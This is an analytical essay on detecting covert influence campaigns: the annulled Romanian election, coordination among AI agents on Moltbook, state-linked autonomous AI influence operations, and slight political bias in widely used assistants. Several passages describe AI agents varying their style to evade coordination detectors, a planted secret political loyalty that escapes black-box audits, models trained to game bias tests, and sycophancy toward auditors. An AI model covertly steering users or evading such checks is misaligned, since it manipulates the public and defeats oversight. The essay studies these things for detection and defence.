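None of these grounds requires a foreign operator. *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale* (Nitu, 2026) reports Dan's statement that Russian influence was not the legal reason for the annulment. A court can find that a candidate broke advertising rules without knowing who organized the advertising. Defenders who point to Russia and critics who say the decision fails without proof of Russia's role therefore both mistake the legal basis of the ruling.

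The president's office conceded that the court's evidence was "incomplete at the time of the ruling," but said later checks had confirmed it. Dan had said in September that the office was preparing a report on the annulment and Russian influence, according to Digi24's *Nicușor Dan a explicat „miza" raportului despre anularea alegerilor din 2024* (2026). By the second anniversary of the annulment in December, there was still no comprehensive official account of who had intervened, how, and on what scale.

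The office also said that the court did not need to measure the campaign's effect, and that the effect was obvious anyway because Georgescu had risen from 3 percent in the polls to 23 percent in two weeks. The first point may be legally right, but the rise alone doesn't show that the campaign had an effect. Polls can miss support for an outsider, and a candidate whose videos appeal to people can rise quickly without breaking any rules. Hidden funding, real enthusiasm or both could have produced much the same rise.

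The illegal promotion could have put Georgescu in the second round without producing all 20 points. The third-placed candidate received about 19.2 percent, so Georgescu would have been eliminated if he had lost roughly 4 points. We don't know whether the promotion gained him that many. The authorities barred him from the new election in May 2025, but the AUR leader George Simion won 41 percent in the first round. This suggests that many Romanians wanted a nationalist president, although some of Simion's voters may have been reacting to the annulment.

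To estimate how the unlabeled videos affected votes, researchers would need TikTok's records of who saw them and how the algorithm would have ranked them without the paid promotion. Even then, they couldn't simply compare the votes of people who saw many with those of people who saw few, because TikTok would have shown more of the videos to users who already liked Georgescu.

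## AI agents acting in large numbers

Most methods for finding a hidden operator assume that unconnected people behave differently and that accounts with the same operator resemble each other. AI agents, programs that post or reply without a person approving each action, can break both assumptions. Thousands of agents with different owners may behave alike because they run on the same AI model, while an operator can tell its own agents to vary everything an analyst would compare.

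### Alike without any contact

Language models give similar answers even to requests that have no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Across a wider set of open-ended requests, answers from two different models were on average 71 to 82 percent similar in meaning. Agents built on competing companies' models may therefore sound alike.

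Unconnected accounts may post the same words because they used the same AI model, just as they may because they are reacting to the same announcement, but a shared model is harder to notice. Suppose a railway announces a fare increase and two accounts both call it "a tax on getting to work." If 1 percent of commuters would think of that phrase, two unconnected commuters would both use it 1 time in 10,000. If an operator would give both accounts the phrase half the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.0001, or 5,000, in favor of an operator. Now suppose both commuters asked the same model to write their complaints, and the phrase appears in 20 percent of its answers. Both would use it 4 percent of the time, and the ratio would fall to 12.5.

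The mistake gets worse with more accounts. About 20 of 2,000 commuters would use the phrase if they wrote for themselves, but about 400 would if they all used the language model. An analyst who based the null model on human writing could take the extra 380 for a campaign.

A better null model would use the AI model's own output. The analyst could ask it for 1,000 complaints about train fares, varying the request as different commuters might, and then check whether the suspect accounts' posts resemble each other more than those complaints do. In practice, the analyst has to guess which model the accounts use and what their owners asked for. A shared mistake is more informative than a shared style. If 50 accounts give the same wrong date for the fare increase, and the model never produces that date when asked in other ways, the accounts probably got it from the same instructions or source.

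### Coordinated without looking alike

An operator can make AI agents look different from one another. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that agents with different slang, profile pictures and posting rhythms may not trigger older detectors.

Such accounts can still depend on each other in ways that no comparison of pairs would reveal. Suppose that agents A and B each post about fares on a random half of all days. Agent C follows this rule:

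| A posted on Monday | B posted on Monday | C posts on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

Knowing what A did on Monday tells us nothing about C, who posts on half of Tuesdays either way. The same goes for B. But if we know what both did, we can predict C perfectly. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question:

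joint information = information from A and B together − information from A alone − information from B alone = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) builds a test on this idea. If A and B always did the same thing, the simple subtraction above would subtract the same information twice. Riedl's method avoids this by separating the information the agents duplicate from the information that only their combination provides. It measures how well the agents' current behavior jointly predicts what happens next, and compares the result with that from shuffled data, in which any real link between the agents is gone.

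Riedl tried the test on groups of agents that had to guess numbers adding up to a hidden total. The agents could not see each other's guesses and learned only whether the group's sum was too high or too low. With plain instructions, their behavior was linked over time, but they did not divide the work well. When Riedl gave each agent a personality and told it to think about what the others might do, the agents settled into different, complementary roles.

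The test has two drawbacks for an analyst of #FreezeFares. It needs a lot of data, since even 20 accounts that each either post or don't on a given day can produce more than a million combinations. It also detects joint behavior whether or not someone is directing it. Riedl's agents adjusted to each other through a shared signal, and commuters who watch the same list of trending topics could do the same.

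### Conventions without a director

Agents can also come to agree on something nobody chose for them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) showed this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, with groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents. In each round, the program paired agents at random, and the two agents in each pair picked a name from the same list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its own last few rounds, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group.

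Nearly all the agents in a group soon used the same name. Some names won more often than others, even when agents tested alone showed no preference between them. This bias came from how early matches and failures affected later choices. A test for selection would probably detect a real advantage for the winning name, although no one had promoted it.

The researchers then added a minority of agents that always used a different name. If this minority was large enough, the whole group switched to its name. The size required ranged from a few percent of the group to much more, depending on the model and on which name was already in use.

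After a switch, almost everyone uses the new name, so a snapshot wouldn't distinguish the planted agents from the rest. The agents' history might, because the planted ones kept using the new name while they were still losing points for it. An analyst could look for accounts that kept posting #FreezeFares for weeks when it brought them no likes or replies. Some would belong to stubborn commuters, but the list would be much shorter than a list of everyone using the hashtag now.

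In the experiment, small groups played a simple game that rewarded them for agreeing. Schroeder and colleagues cite it when they suggest that large groups of agents might abandon the rules their designers gave them, but that prediction is about a very different setting.

### The heartbeat of Moltbook

The largest public test of what agents do together began in late January 2026, when the discussion site Moltbook opened. AI agents could post there, and people could only read. Within days, accounts on the site had claimed to be conscious, called humanity obsolete and announced a crustacean-themed religion, Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity."

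Others suspected that people were behind the most dramatic posts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of 226,938 posts to try to separate those prompted by people from those the agents made on their own. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes each agent on a schedule called its "heartbeat," which Moltbook's instructions set at every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent running on its own would post at regular intervals, and that an owner telling it to post immediately would disrupt that pattern.

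Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

The coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts is their standard deviation divided by their average. If posts are equally likely at any moment, the coefficient is 1. A higher figure means that posts come in bursts. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours average 4 hours and have a coefficient of about 0.18, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2 and 16 hours have the same average but a coefficient of about 1.7.

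Li classed agents with values below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as ambiguous. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous and 54.8 percent human-influenced. The other 46,094 agents had posted too little to classify.

Five posts also have only four gaps between them, and four random gaps have about a 13 percent chance of producing a coefficient below 0.5. Some of the agents in the autonomous group may therefore have posted at evenly spaced times by luck.

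### What set off a post, and who chose its message

Even with many posts, timing shows at most what triggered them, not who chose their subject. An owner can write "promote the Church of Molt" into an agent's instructions and leave it running for a month. Another owner can tell an agent to post right now but let the model pick the subject. The table applies Li's cutoffs to four invented agents.

| Agent | What triggers its posts | Who chose the message | Coefficient | Li's class |
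|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes its owner's religion every four hours | Schedule | Owner | Near 0 | Autonomous |
| Wakes every four hours and posts half the time, on subjects the model picks | Schedule | Model | 0.71 | Ambiguous |
| Posts every four hours on subjects the model picks, for three days before and three days after a 44-hour outage | Schedule | Model | 1.3 | Human-influenced |
| Posts in bursts whenever its owner says "post something" | Owner | Model | Above 1 | Human-influenced |

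Only the last agent fits Li's reasoning, and even that agent's owner didn't choose the message. The second agent matters because Li says that agents decide at each heartbeat whether to post. An agent that posts at random on a fraction p of its heartbeats has a coefficient of √(1 − p), so it has to post on more than three-quarters of them to count as autonomous. The third agent would have a coefficient near zero without the shutdown. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second, but doesn't mention removing the gap caused by the shutdown.

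Li also checked whether irregular agents wrote more of what a person might order, such as advertising or reports of a completed task, and found almost no association. Li concludes that timing and content measure different aspects of human influence. That is possible, but the result would look the same if timing didn't measure human influence well.

### The shutdown

Li's main check on the method was a natural experiment. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone, and the site went offline. When it returned on February 3, every agent's login had expired, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li takes this as confirmation that the irregular agents were the ones people were directing.

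But a person had to reconnect every agent that came back. A quick return shows that the owner was paying attention that day, but it doesn't show that the owner was writing the posts. Agents that had posted both before and after the shutdown also had one very long gap between posts, which would raise their coefficients. More than 37,000 agents joined later and had no such gap, so the comparison with the overall figure was uneven.

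Li also uses the restart to support the opposite prediction. The share of regular agents rose from 9.2 percent around the time of the shutdown to 47.9 percent between February 3 and 6. Li says this happened because agents on a heartbeat needed no manual reconnection and resumed before their human operators did. The shutdown doesn't test the method if it counts as support whether irregular or regular agents return first.

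The dates are uncertain too. Li describes a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. The paper also counts 101 comments from four accounts on February 2, when the site should have been offline. Li acknowledges doing the study in under three weeks and says errors may remain.

Researchers could test the method properly by running 100 agents of their own, prompting half by hand and leaving the rest alone, so that they would know which agents belonged in which group. Li suggests a similar experiment.

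### Six viral episodes

Li then traced six of Moltbook's best-known themes to the first posts that used certain keywords, and compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first poster | Share before | Share after | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% | 4.0% | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% | 0.18% | Probably human |
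| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | Not given | 2.48 times lower | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 0.43% | 0.06% | Probably human |
| "My human" | Unclassified | 17.2% | 4.4% | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 0.75% | 0.48% | Mixed |

None of the six trends came from a clearly autonomous agent, but Li could classify only four of the first posters, and only 15.3 percent of all agents were autonomous. If autonomous agents were as likely as others to start a trend, four first posters would still include none of them about 51 percent of the time (0.847⁴).

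The falling shares don't show that people were the cause either. "My human," a phrase agents use for their owners, became 3.9 times rarer, a bigger fall than for consciousness or Crustafarianism, yet Li attributes the phrase to the site. Moltbook's instructions suggested that agents share something they had "helped your human with today." Thousands of agents used similar words because they had all received the same instruction file, which is a clear example of a common cause.

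Li cites stronger evidence, independent of timing, that people staged much of the drama. Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that the open database let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist. So Li may well be right about the viral episodes, but the timing method adds little to the case.

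### Four accounts and a third of the comments

Timing was more useful for finding accounts that acted together. Four accounts wrote 32.4 percent of the comments Li collected in the first period, nearly all on February 5. Each of 877 posts had comments from at least two of these accounts, typically 12 seconds apart.

A text comparison would probably have missed these accounts, because each one's comments were more varied than a typical agent's. Li suggests the accounts used many different prompts. Schroeder and colleagues warn about this kind of disguise, but it failed here because the operator hadn't varied the timing.

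On a site for people, repeated gaps of 12 seconds between accounts' responses would be nearly conclusive evidence of coordination. Such gaps are weaker evidence among agents, which respond faster. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2.2 million comments, reports a median wait of only 34 seconds for a post's first comment. But the four accounts took about 12 minutes on average to respond to a new post, so unrelated programs would not often have responded within seconds of each other. The four were very probably working together, though the timing doesn't show whether they had one owner or several.

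### Other studies of the same site

Later studies differ on how much Moltbook's agents affected each other. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,335 agents for a month and concluded that they respond to rewards and adopt the customs of each community. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that agents ignored feedback and were hardly influenced by the agents they talked to. They wrote that the way each agent's posts changed over time appeared to depend on its model or its original instructions.

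The two teams' findings conflict partly because they measured different things. Among other things, Feng and colleagues looked at how much agents posted. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most popular one. They took a share above one half, which was typical of popular agents, as a sign that approval had encouraged the agent to post more. But an agent's early posts may have got the most votes because the site was less crowded then, in which case most of its posts would come later whether or not it responded to votes. Li, Li and Zhou looked at what the posts were about, which is closer to what we would need to know to understand how an opinion spreads.

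Feng and colleagues also compared agents' posts with the personalities in their public profiles. They set a similarity threshold that 5 percent of random pairings of posts and profiles would pass, and only 5.8 percent of posts passed it when compared with their own agent's profile. Profiles were therefore almost no help in predicting what an agent would post. If the model mattered more than the profile, as Li, Li and Zhou suspect, many of Moltbook's apparent trends may have come from a few widely used models rather than from agents persuading each other.

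The biggest event in the data came from a token-trading scheme that required agents to publish posts containing a short piece of code. On February 9 it produced 356,389 posts, or 96 percent of the day's total. A detector that compared text would have flagged the agents as an enormous coordinated group. Each owner could have joined separately to get tokens, much as people in Veles started websites for the advertising money, or a few owners could have run most of the agents. We would need records of who owned the agents to know which happened.

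The earlier study's data is also incomplete. Li describes the 226,938 posts as everything on the site through February 10, but this one scheme produced more posts than that in a single day.

Brach and colleagues cite another study's finding that activity on Moltbook peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that people often prompted the agents. It could also mean that many agents ran on computers that their owners switched off at night. Brach and colleagues also report doubts about how many participants were independent. A large share of the 1.5 million accounts may have come from a single network, so counting each agent as a separate voice could mean counting the same few owners thousands of times.

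### Campaigns run by agents

In September 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reported that agents had begun posing as people on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, unlike on Moltbook. US officials and security researchers told the newspaper that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used freely available Chinese models, in most cases with the safeguards turned off. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts by themselves and filled them with false posts about politics. The officials, who spoke anonymously, said it was one of the first times that such agents had handled every stage of a campaign, though the report called the campaigns crude.

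Maor Sellek, co-founder of one of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, said that it had bought 10,000 accounts and given agents control of them, but that only about 1,000 worked, The Jerusalem Post reported. The agents commented on posts to increase engagement, without much success. Some posts supported Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, before an election, and others opposed him. Sellek denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and called the work defensive research.

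The posts don't show who is right, because a company testing what agents can do might well have them argue both sides, and so might one that wanted to inflame the debate or had several clients. It would support IntelEye's version if the company had written down its research plan before buying the accounts, while a contract with a political client would support the other version.

### How much the agents decide

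In October, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous "swarms" conducting influence operations at scale. The apparent contradiction with the New York Times comes largely from their definition. They count a large number of automated accounts as a swarm only if the agents keep their identities or roles over time, share information, adapt to what happens and pursue a common goal with some independence. The researchers describe four levels of automation. The last column of the table below gives evidence that could place a campaign at each level.

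| Level | What the AI does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted writing | Drafts or translates posts for people who run the campaign | Drafts in an AI company's records |
| Coordinated personas | Maintains many distinct characters that people direct | Instructions from staff to the accounts |
| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages or targets when engagement changes, with less supervision | Changes of tactics with no matching instruction from staff |
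| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes its intermediate goals and reassigns tasks | Records of the agents' own plans |

The operations OpenAI described in October, in which staff used ChatGPT to write articles and reports, were mostly at the first level. The campaigns in the New York Times report went further, but a crude campaign that opens accounts and posts on its own may not adapt. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues treat the fourth level as speculative and expect mixed teams of people and AI to be the more immediate problem.

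The second and third levels can look identical from outside. Suppose the platform stops counting #FreezeFares toward its trending list and 2,000 accounts switch to #FaresFreeze within an hour. Either an employee or a program detected the change, and investigators would need internal records to find out which.

If the agents in a swarm had changed their intermediate goals, knowing that a client had hired them to stop the fare increase might no longer be enough to predict what they would post, even though the client would still be responsible for launching them.

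### Proposed defenses

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose several defenses in their 2025 paper and admit that none would be foolproof. They hope mainly to make large campaigns more expensive and easier to detect.

| Proposal | How it would help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors that scan live posts for unlikely coordination, with public audits | Platforms could act during a campaign | Operators can train agents to imitate a real protest |
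| Simulated swarms | Researchers can test detectors on campaigns they fully understand | Real operators may behave differently |
| Stronger proof that a person is behind an account | Running thousands of fake people would cost more | Many people lack identification, and dissidents need anonymity |
| Labels on posts that probably come from a swarm | Users could hide them | A swarm could falsely report its opponents |
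| Less money for fake engagement | Commercial operators would earn less | A government may not care about profit |
| An international observatory | Researchers could combine evidence from many platforms | It needs data that platforms may not share |

Proof of personhood most directly addresses the problem of shared models. If a platform knew that 2,000 posts came from 2,000 different people, it would matter much less that their agents had all used the same AI model and written in the same style. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people verify themselves but post anonymously, and they note that openly labeled AI tools could help people who lack time or struggle with a language. But verification wouldn't show whether a consultancy had paid the people posting, and criminals can hijack verified accounts.

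Simulation gets around the lack of reliable labels that weakened Li's study. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) describes a simulated platform with up to 100,000 agents. The platform records each actor's goal, what every agent did and who saw it, so researchers can check whether a detector finds the right accounts. It also tracks changes in the simulated users' beliefs, but these depend on rules the designers set. The system is therefore better suited to testing detectors than to predicting how many real voters a campaign would persuade.

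### Whether agents change opinion

DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it unsettled whether these campaigns influence public opinion. Research cited by Schroeder and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they do. It found that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content from the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts in 2016, and that the content had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. AI agents could produce far more posts than the agency's staff did and still reach mostly the same few people.

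AI models are clearly persuasive in experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute study of nearly 20,000 conversations about policy, in which AI models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence of similar persuasion outside such studies. People in an experiment have agreed to a conversation, whereas someone scrolling past a comment online can ignore it.

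The lack of evidence that AI agents shift public opinion counts against a large effect, even though researchers tend to miss the best-hidden campaigns. If agents could routinely move a whole country's opinion by 5 points, pollsters would have a good chance of noticing, even without knowing the cause, but they would probably miss a shift of half a point.

Some operators may not be trying to persuade anyone. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) introduce an interview with Linvill and Warren by saying that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe, and instead try to change what they talk about. Linvill, Warren and their colleagues followed invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, from social media into Google searches. Searches are a good measure of attention but not of belief, since a person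 who looks up one of these stories may be checking whether it is false.

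## A slight bias in one widely used AI model

Suppose 200 million people use the same AI assistant, and whenever they discuss a train fare increase with it, it makes the case for the increase sound slightly better than the case against. It might mention the railway's debts before the commuters' complaints, or call the increase "necessary" in one answer out of fifty. If someone intended this, it would be a pure case of diffuse optimization. No accounts would be acting together, so a search for similar accounts would find nothing, and outsiders couldn't collect the answers because they would appear in private conversations.

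Reading the answers one at a time wouldn't help much either. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, describe bias of this kind as "only detectable in aggregate." They point out that saying a speech was well received but contained controversial claims leaves a different impression from stating the same facts in reverse order. Either order gives a fair summary, so only a consistent preference for one of them over many speeches would be a bias.

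The assistant also needs opportunities to influence voters. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 US conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, during one week. About 5.75 percent touched on politics or social issues, 0.51 percent were about elections or voting, and 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, politics came up in about 10 percent of conversations and elections in more than 5 percent. People were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures. A slight bias might matter most there, because voters have heard little about them from anyone else.

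### Four sources of a lean

A model can become biased during training without anyone intending it. Companies adjust their models using ratings from people, who tend to prefer answers they agree with, and the text a model learns from may favor one side.

A developer, or one employee acting alone, could also introduce such a bias deliberately. In May 2025, when some people asked the chatbot Grok about baseball or sinus treatments, it also told them about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, use the episode to illustrate a common fear that a company could change a chatbot's instructions or training to steer its users. A subtler change would be harder to notice. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a narrow loyalty to one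 politician in test models. Outside audits mostly missed it, but checks of the training data found it.

The model might have learned a goal that nobody gave it, such as getting a policy adopted. This is the most speculative of the four possibilities, and none of the audits described below found evidence of it, though they weren't designed to look for it. Finally, outsiders can publish material for the model to read.

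| Source of the lean | Who has a target | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accident of training | Nobody | Training data and raters' choices |
| Developer or insider | The company or the employee | The model's instructions, training records and internal messages |
| Learned goal | The model | Changes in behavior that no instruction explains |
| Outsiders | Whoever published the material | The sources behind the answers, and when they appeared |

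### The fake video about James Talarico

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported that the real person whose name the video used said he was not the man in it. More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika and other researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers.

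The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when asked about it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, citing tests by the monitoring company NewsGuard, adds that AI Overview supported its answer with sources that didn't mention the matter. The group behind the video presumably had a target, but the chatbots could repeat the claim without one. It isn't clear that the group was trying to influence chatbots. If it was, we might expect to find the claim on many obscure websites that chatbots search but few people read.

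The chatbots had been asked about a "data void," a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Data voids help explain why tests of chatbots disagree so much. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all of them corrected the error. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that two models each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of their 128 answers. But the researchers deliberately chose subjects with little mainstream coverage, so we can't apply that figure to ordinary questions.

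The Talarico video was a conspicuous falsehood, and fact-checkers challenged it within a day. An outsider who wanted to give the model a slight, lasting bias would have to keep supplying material on subjects that journalists ignore.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues tested how a chatbot's covert bias affects people's opinions. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

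| Treatment | Shift in standard deviations | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 95 percent confidence interval for support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight covert weeks | 0.034 | 1 percentage point | −1.6 to 3.7 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The 1-point shift is not distinguishable from zero. The combined result from three questions, measured in standard deviations, is barely distinguishable from zero, and only because the researchers had planned to test for a shift in one direction.

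The effect was small partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject. But even among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert mentions were also short, typically 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open group.

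Timing may have mattered too. Participants answered the final questions right after the open conversation, but the last covert argument could have been weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert argument in the final 24 hours, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, although these people may differ from the rest in other ways.

The covert chatbot also differed from our fare assistant in that it introduced a subject, whereas a model with a slight bias could simply slant its answers when users raised one. A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to this second case. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a balanced account or a more positive one. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A bias can therefore change minds when people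 discuss the subject, so its effect depends heavily on how often they do.

The same lean could also have different effects in different assistants, because some models may be more persuasive than others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

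People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade its users both effectively and secretly. They also note that an effect this small could matter in a close election, since 1 percent of 100 million voters is a million people.

### How many people a test needs

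To detect a small shift in opinion, an analyst needs two very large groups, one that used the leaning model and one that didn't. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is close to evenly split, the usual formula is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ d²

Here d is the shift, with 1 percentage point written as 0.01. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, or an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift. Detecting a 1-point shift takes about 39,200 people per group. Detecting a 0.1-point shift takes about 3.9 million per group, because a shift one-tenth as large requires 100 times as many people.

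The covert experiment had 2,566 people in its final comparison. Its 1-point estimate had a standard error of 1.36 points, so the experiment had 80 percent power only for shifts of about 3.8 points (2.8 × 1.36) or more. It is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a real shift of 1 point.

Asking the same people before and after reduces the number of people needed, because an analyst can adjust for what they already thought. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment roughly halves that number, to about 20,000 per group to detect a 1-point shift.

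A lean is harder to detect when few people discuss the subject with the assistant. If it moves those who discuss fares by 1 point, but only a tenth of users ever do, the average shift across all users is 0.1 point. The analyst then needs the 3.9 million people per group, unless they can identify in advance who is likely to raise the subject. An ordinary opinion poll is far too small to detect a shift of this size.

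### Designs that could work

The company that runs the assistant could randomly give half its users one version of the model and half another, then survey both groups. This is the cleanest way to measure an effect on opinion, but it measures only the difference between the versions. If both versions are equally biased toward the fare increase, the experiment will show no effect. If 1 in 100 users answered the survey, the company would have to invite about 785 million to detect a difference of 0.1 point. Velez and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind on their own platform, but no AI company appears to have published one that measures its own users' political opinions.

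Staggered updates create a natural experiment. Suppose a company updates the assistant in half of a country's regions on March 1 and in the rest on April 1. During March, support for a fare freeze falls from 50 to 48.5 percent in the first group of regions and from 50 to 49 percent in the second. National news should affect both groups similarly, so the extra half-point fall is an estimate of the update's effect. But local events could also cause it, especially if there are only a few regions, and an update usually changes many things besides how the assistant discusses train fares. This design seems to have been only proposed so far for studying political leanings, not used.

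It is far easier to measure the bias directly by sending identical prompts to many models. If an assistant favored the increase in 53 percent of its answers instead of 50, about 2,200 independent answers, which a program can collect quickly, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Velez and colleagues suggest repeating such audits so that outsiders notice when a chatbot starts answering the same prompts in a more political way.

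Other companies' models are an imperfect baseline because different models often give similar answers. Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated the same accusation against Talarico, so comparing them with each other would have revealed nothing. A dated archive of each model's earlier answers is a useful second baseline. Neither baseline can measure how far a bias has changed opinion. An analyst would also need to know how many people had the relevant conversations and how much each conversation changed their views.

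### What audits of political lean have found

Phan and colleagues gave models matching requests about subjects from opposite sides of politics, such as gun control and the right to bear arms. In one example, GPT-5.5 refused to write a blanket attack on Islam but wrote a long critique of Christianity. Another AI model judged whether each pair of answers used the same tone and framing. A model would score 100 percent if the judge found no bias in any pair. The leading models scored between 25 and 47 percent. The lowest and highest scores both came from versions of Grok, so one company's results can vary a lot between versions.

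A low score doesn't necessarily mean the model consistently leans one way. The score measures how much two answers differ, but not which side benefits, so a model that favored the left on guns and the right on taxes could score as low as one that always favored the left. The method also assumes the two subjects in a pair deserve the same treatment. If the evidence for one claim is stronger, an accurate model should sound more confident about it.

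AI graders can disagree about what counts as fair. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude's grades with those of GPT-5 on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. The gap between the graders was largest for the model Llama 4.

Companies have a commercial reason to score well on bias tests. Fortune (2025) reports that President Trump signed an order in July 2025 barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice truthfulness to "ideological agendas." A company could respond by making its model fairer, or by training it to do well on the best-known tests.

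The biggest dispute is whether a model has a fixed lean to measure. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models three standard political questionnaires, and all six leaned left by default. The researchers then repeated many of the questions with one added sentence in which the asker claimed a political identity. The table shows how often the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 500 questions that divide the two parties.

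| Who is asking | Answers closer to Democrats' (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel think the models' answers partly reflect a guess about what the questioner wants to hear. When asked which answer an unidentified questioner was hoping for, the models chose the Democratic one 75 percent of the time. They usually assumed the questioner was a researcher, pollster or academic.

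The model still leans one way by default, and many users never state their politics. But if an assistant mostly agrees with whoever is talking to it, 200 million conversations won't push everyone the same way. They might strengthen the views people already hold, leaving national support for the fare increase unchanged while the two sides move further apart. An audit that used only the default prompt would instead predict a shift toward one side.

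### A fixed bias or a goal

A model can be biased without being an optimizer, which would also adapt its behavior to reach its target. A tester could look for such adaptation by changing the audience, the stakes or the available routes to the target.

| What the tester changes | A fixed bias predicts | A political goal predicts | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | The same lean for everyone | Different arguments that lead to the same conclusion | Yes, in part (Törnberg and Schimmel) |
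| How much the answer could matter | The same lean in a safe seat and a close race | A stronger lean in the close race | Apparently only a proposal |
| Which routes are open | No change elsewhere when one route closes | More lean elsewhere when one route closes | Apparently only a proposal |

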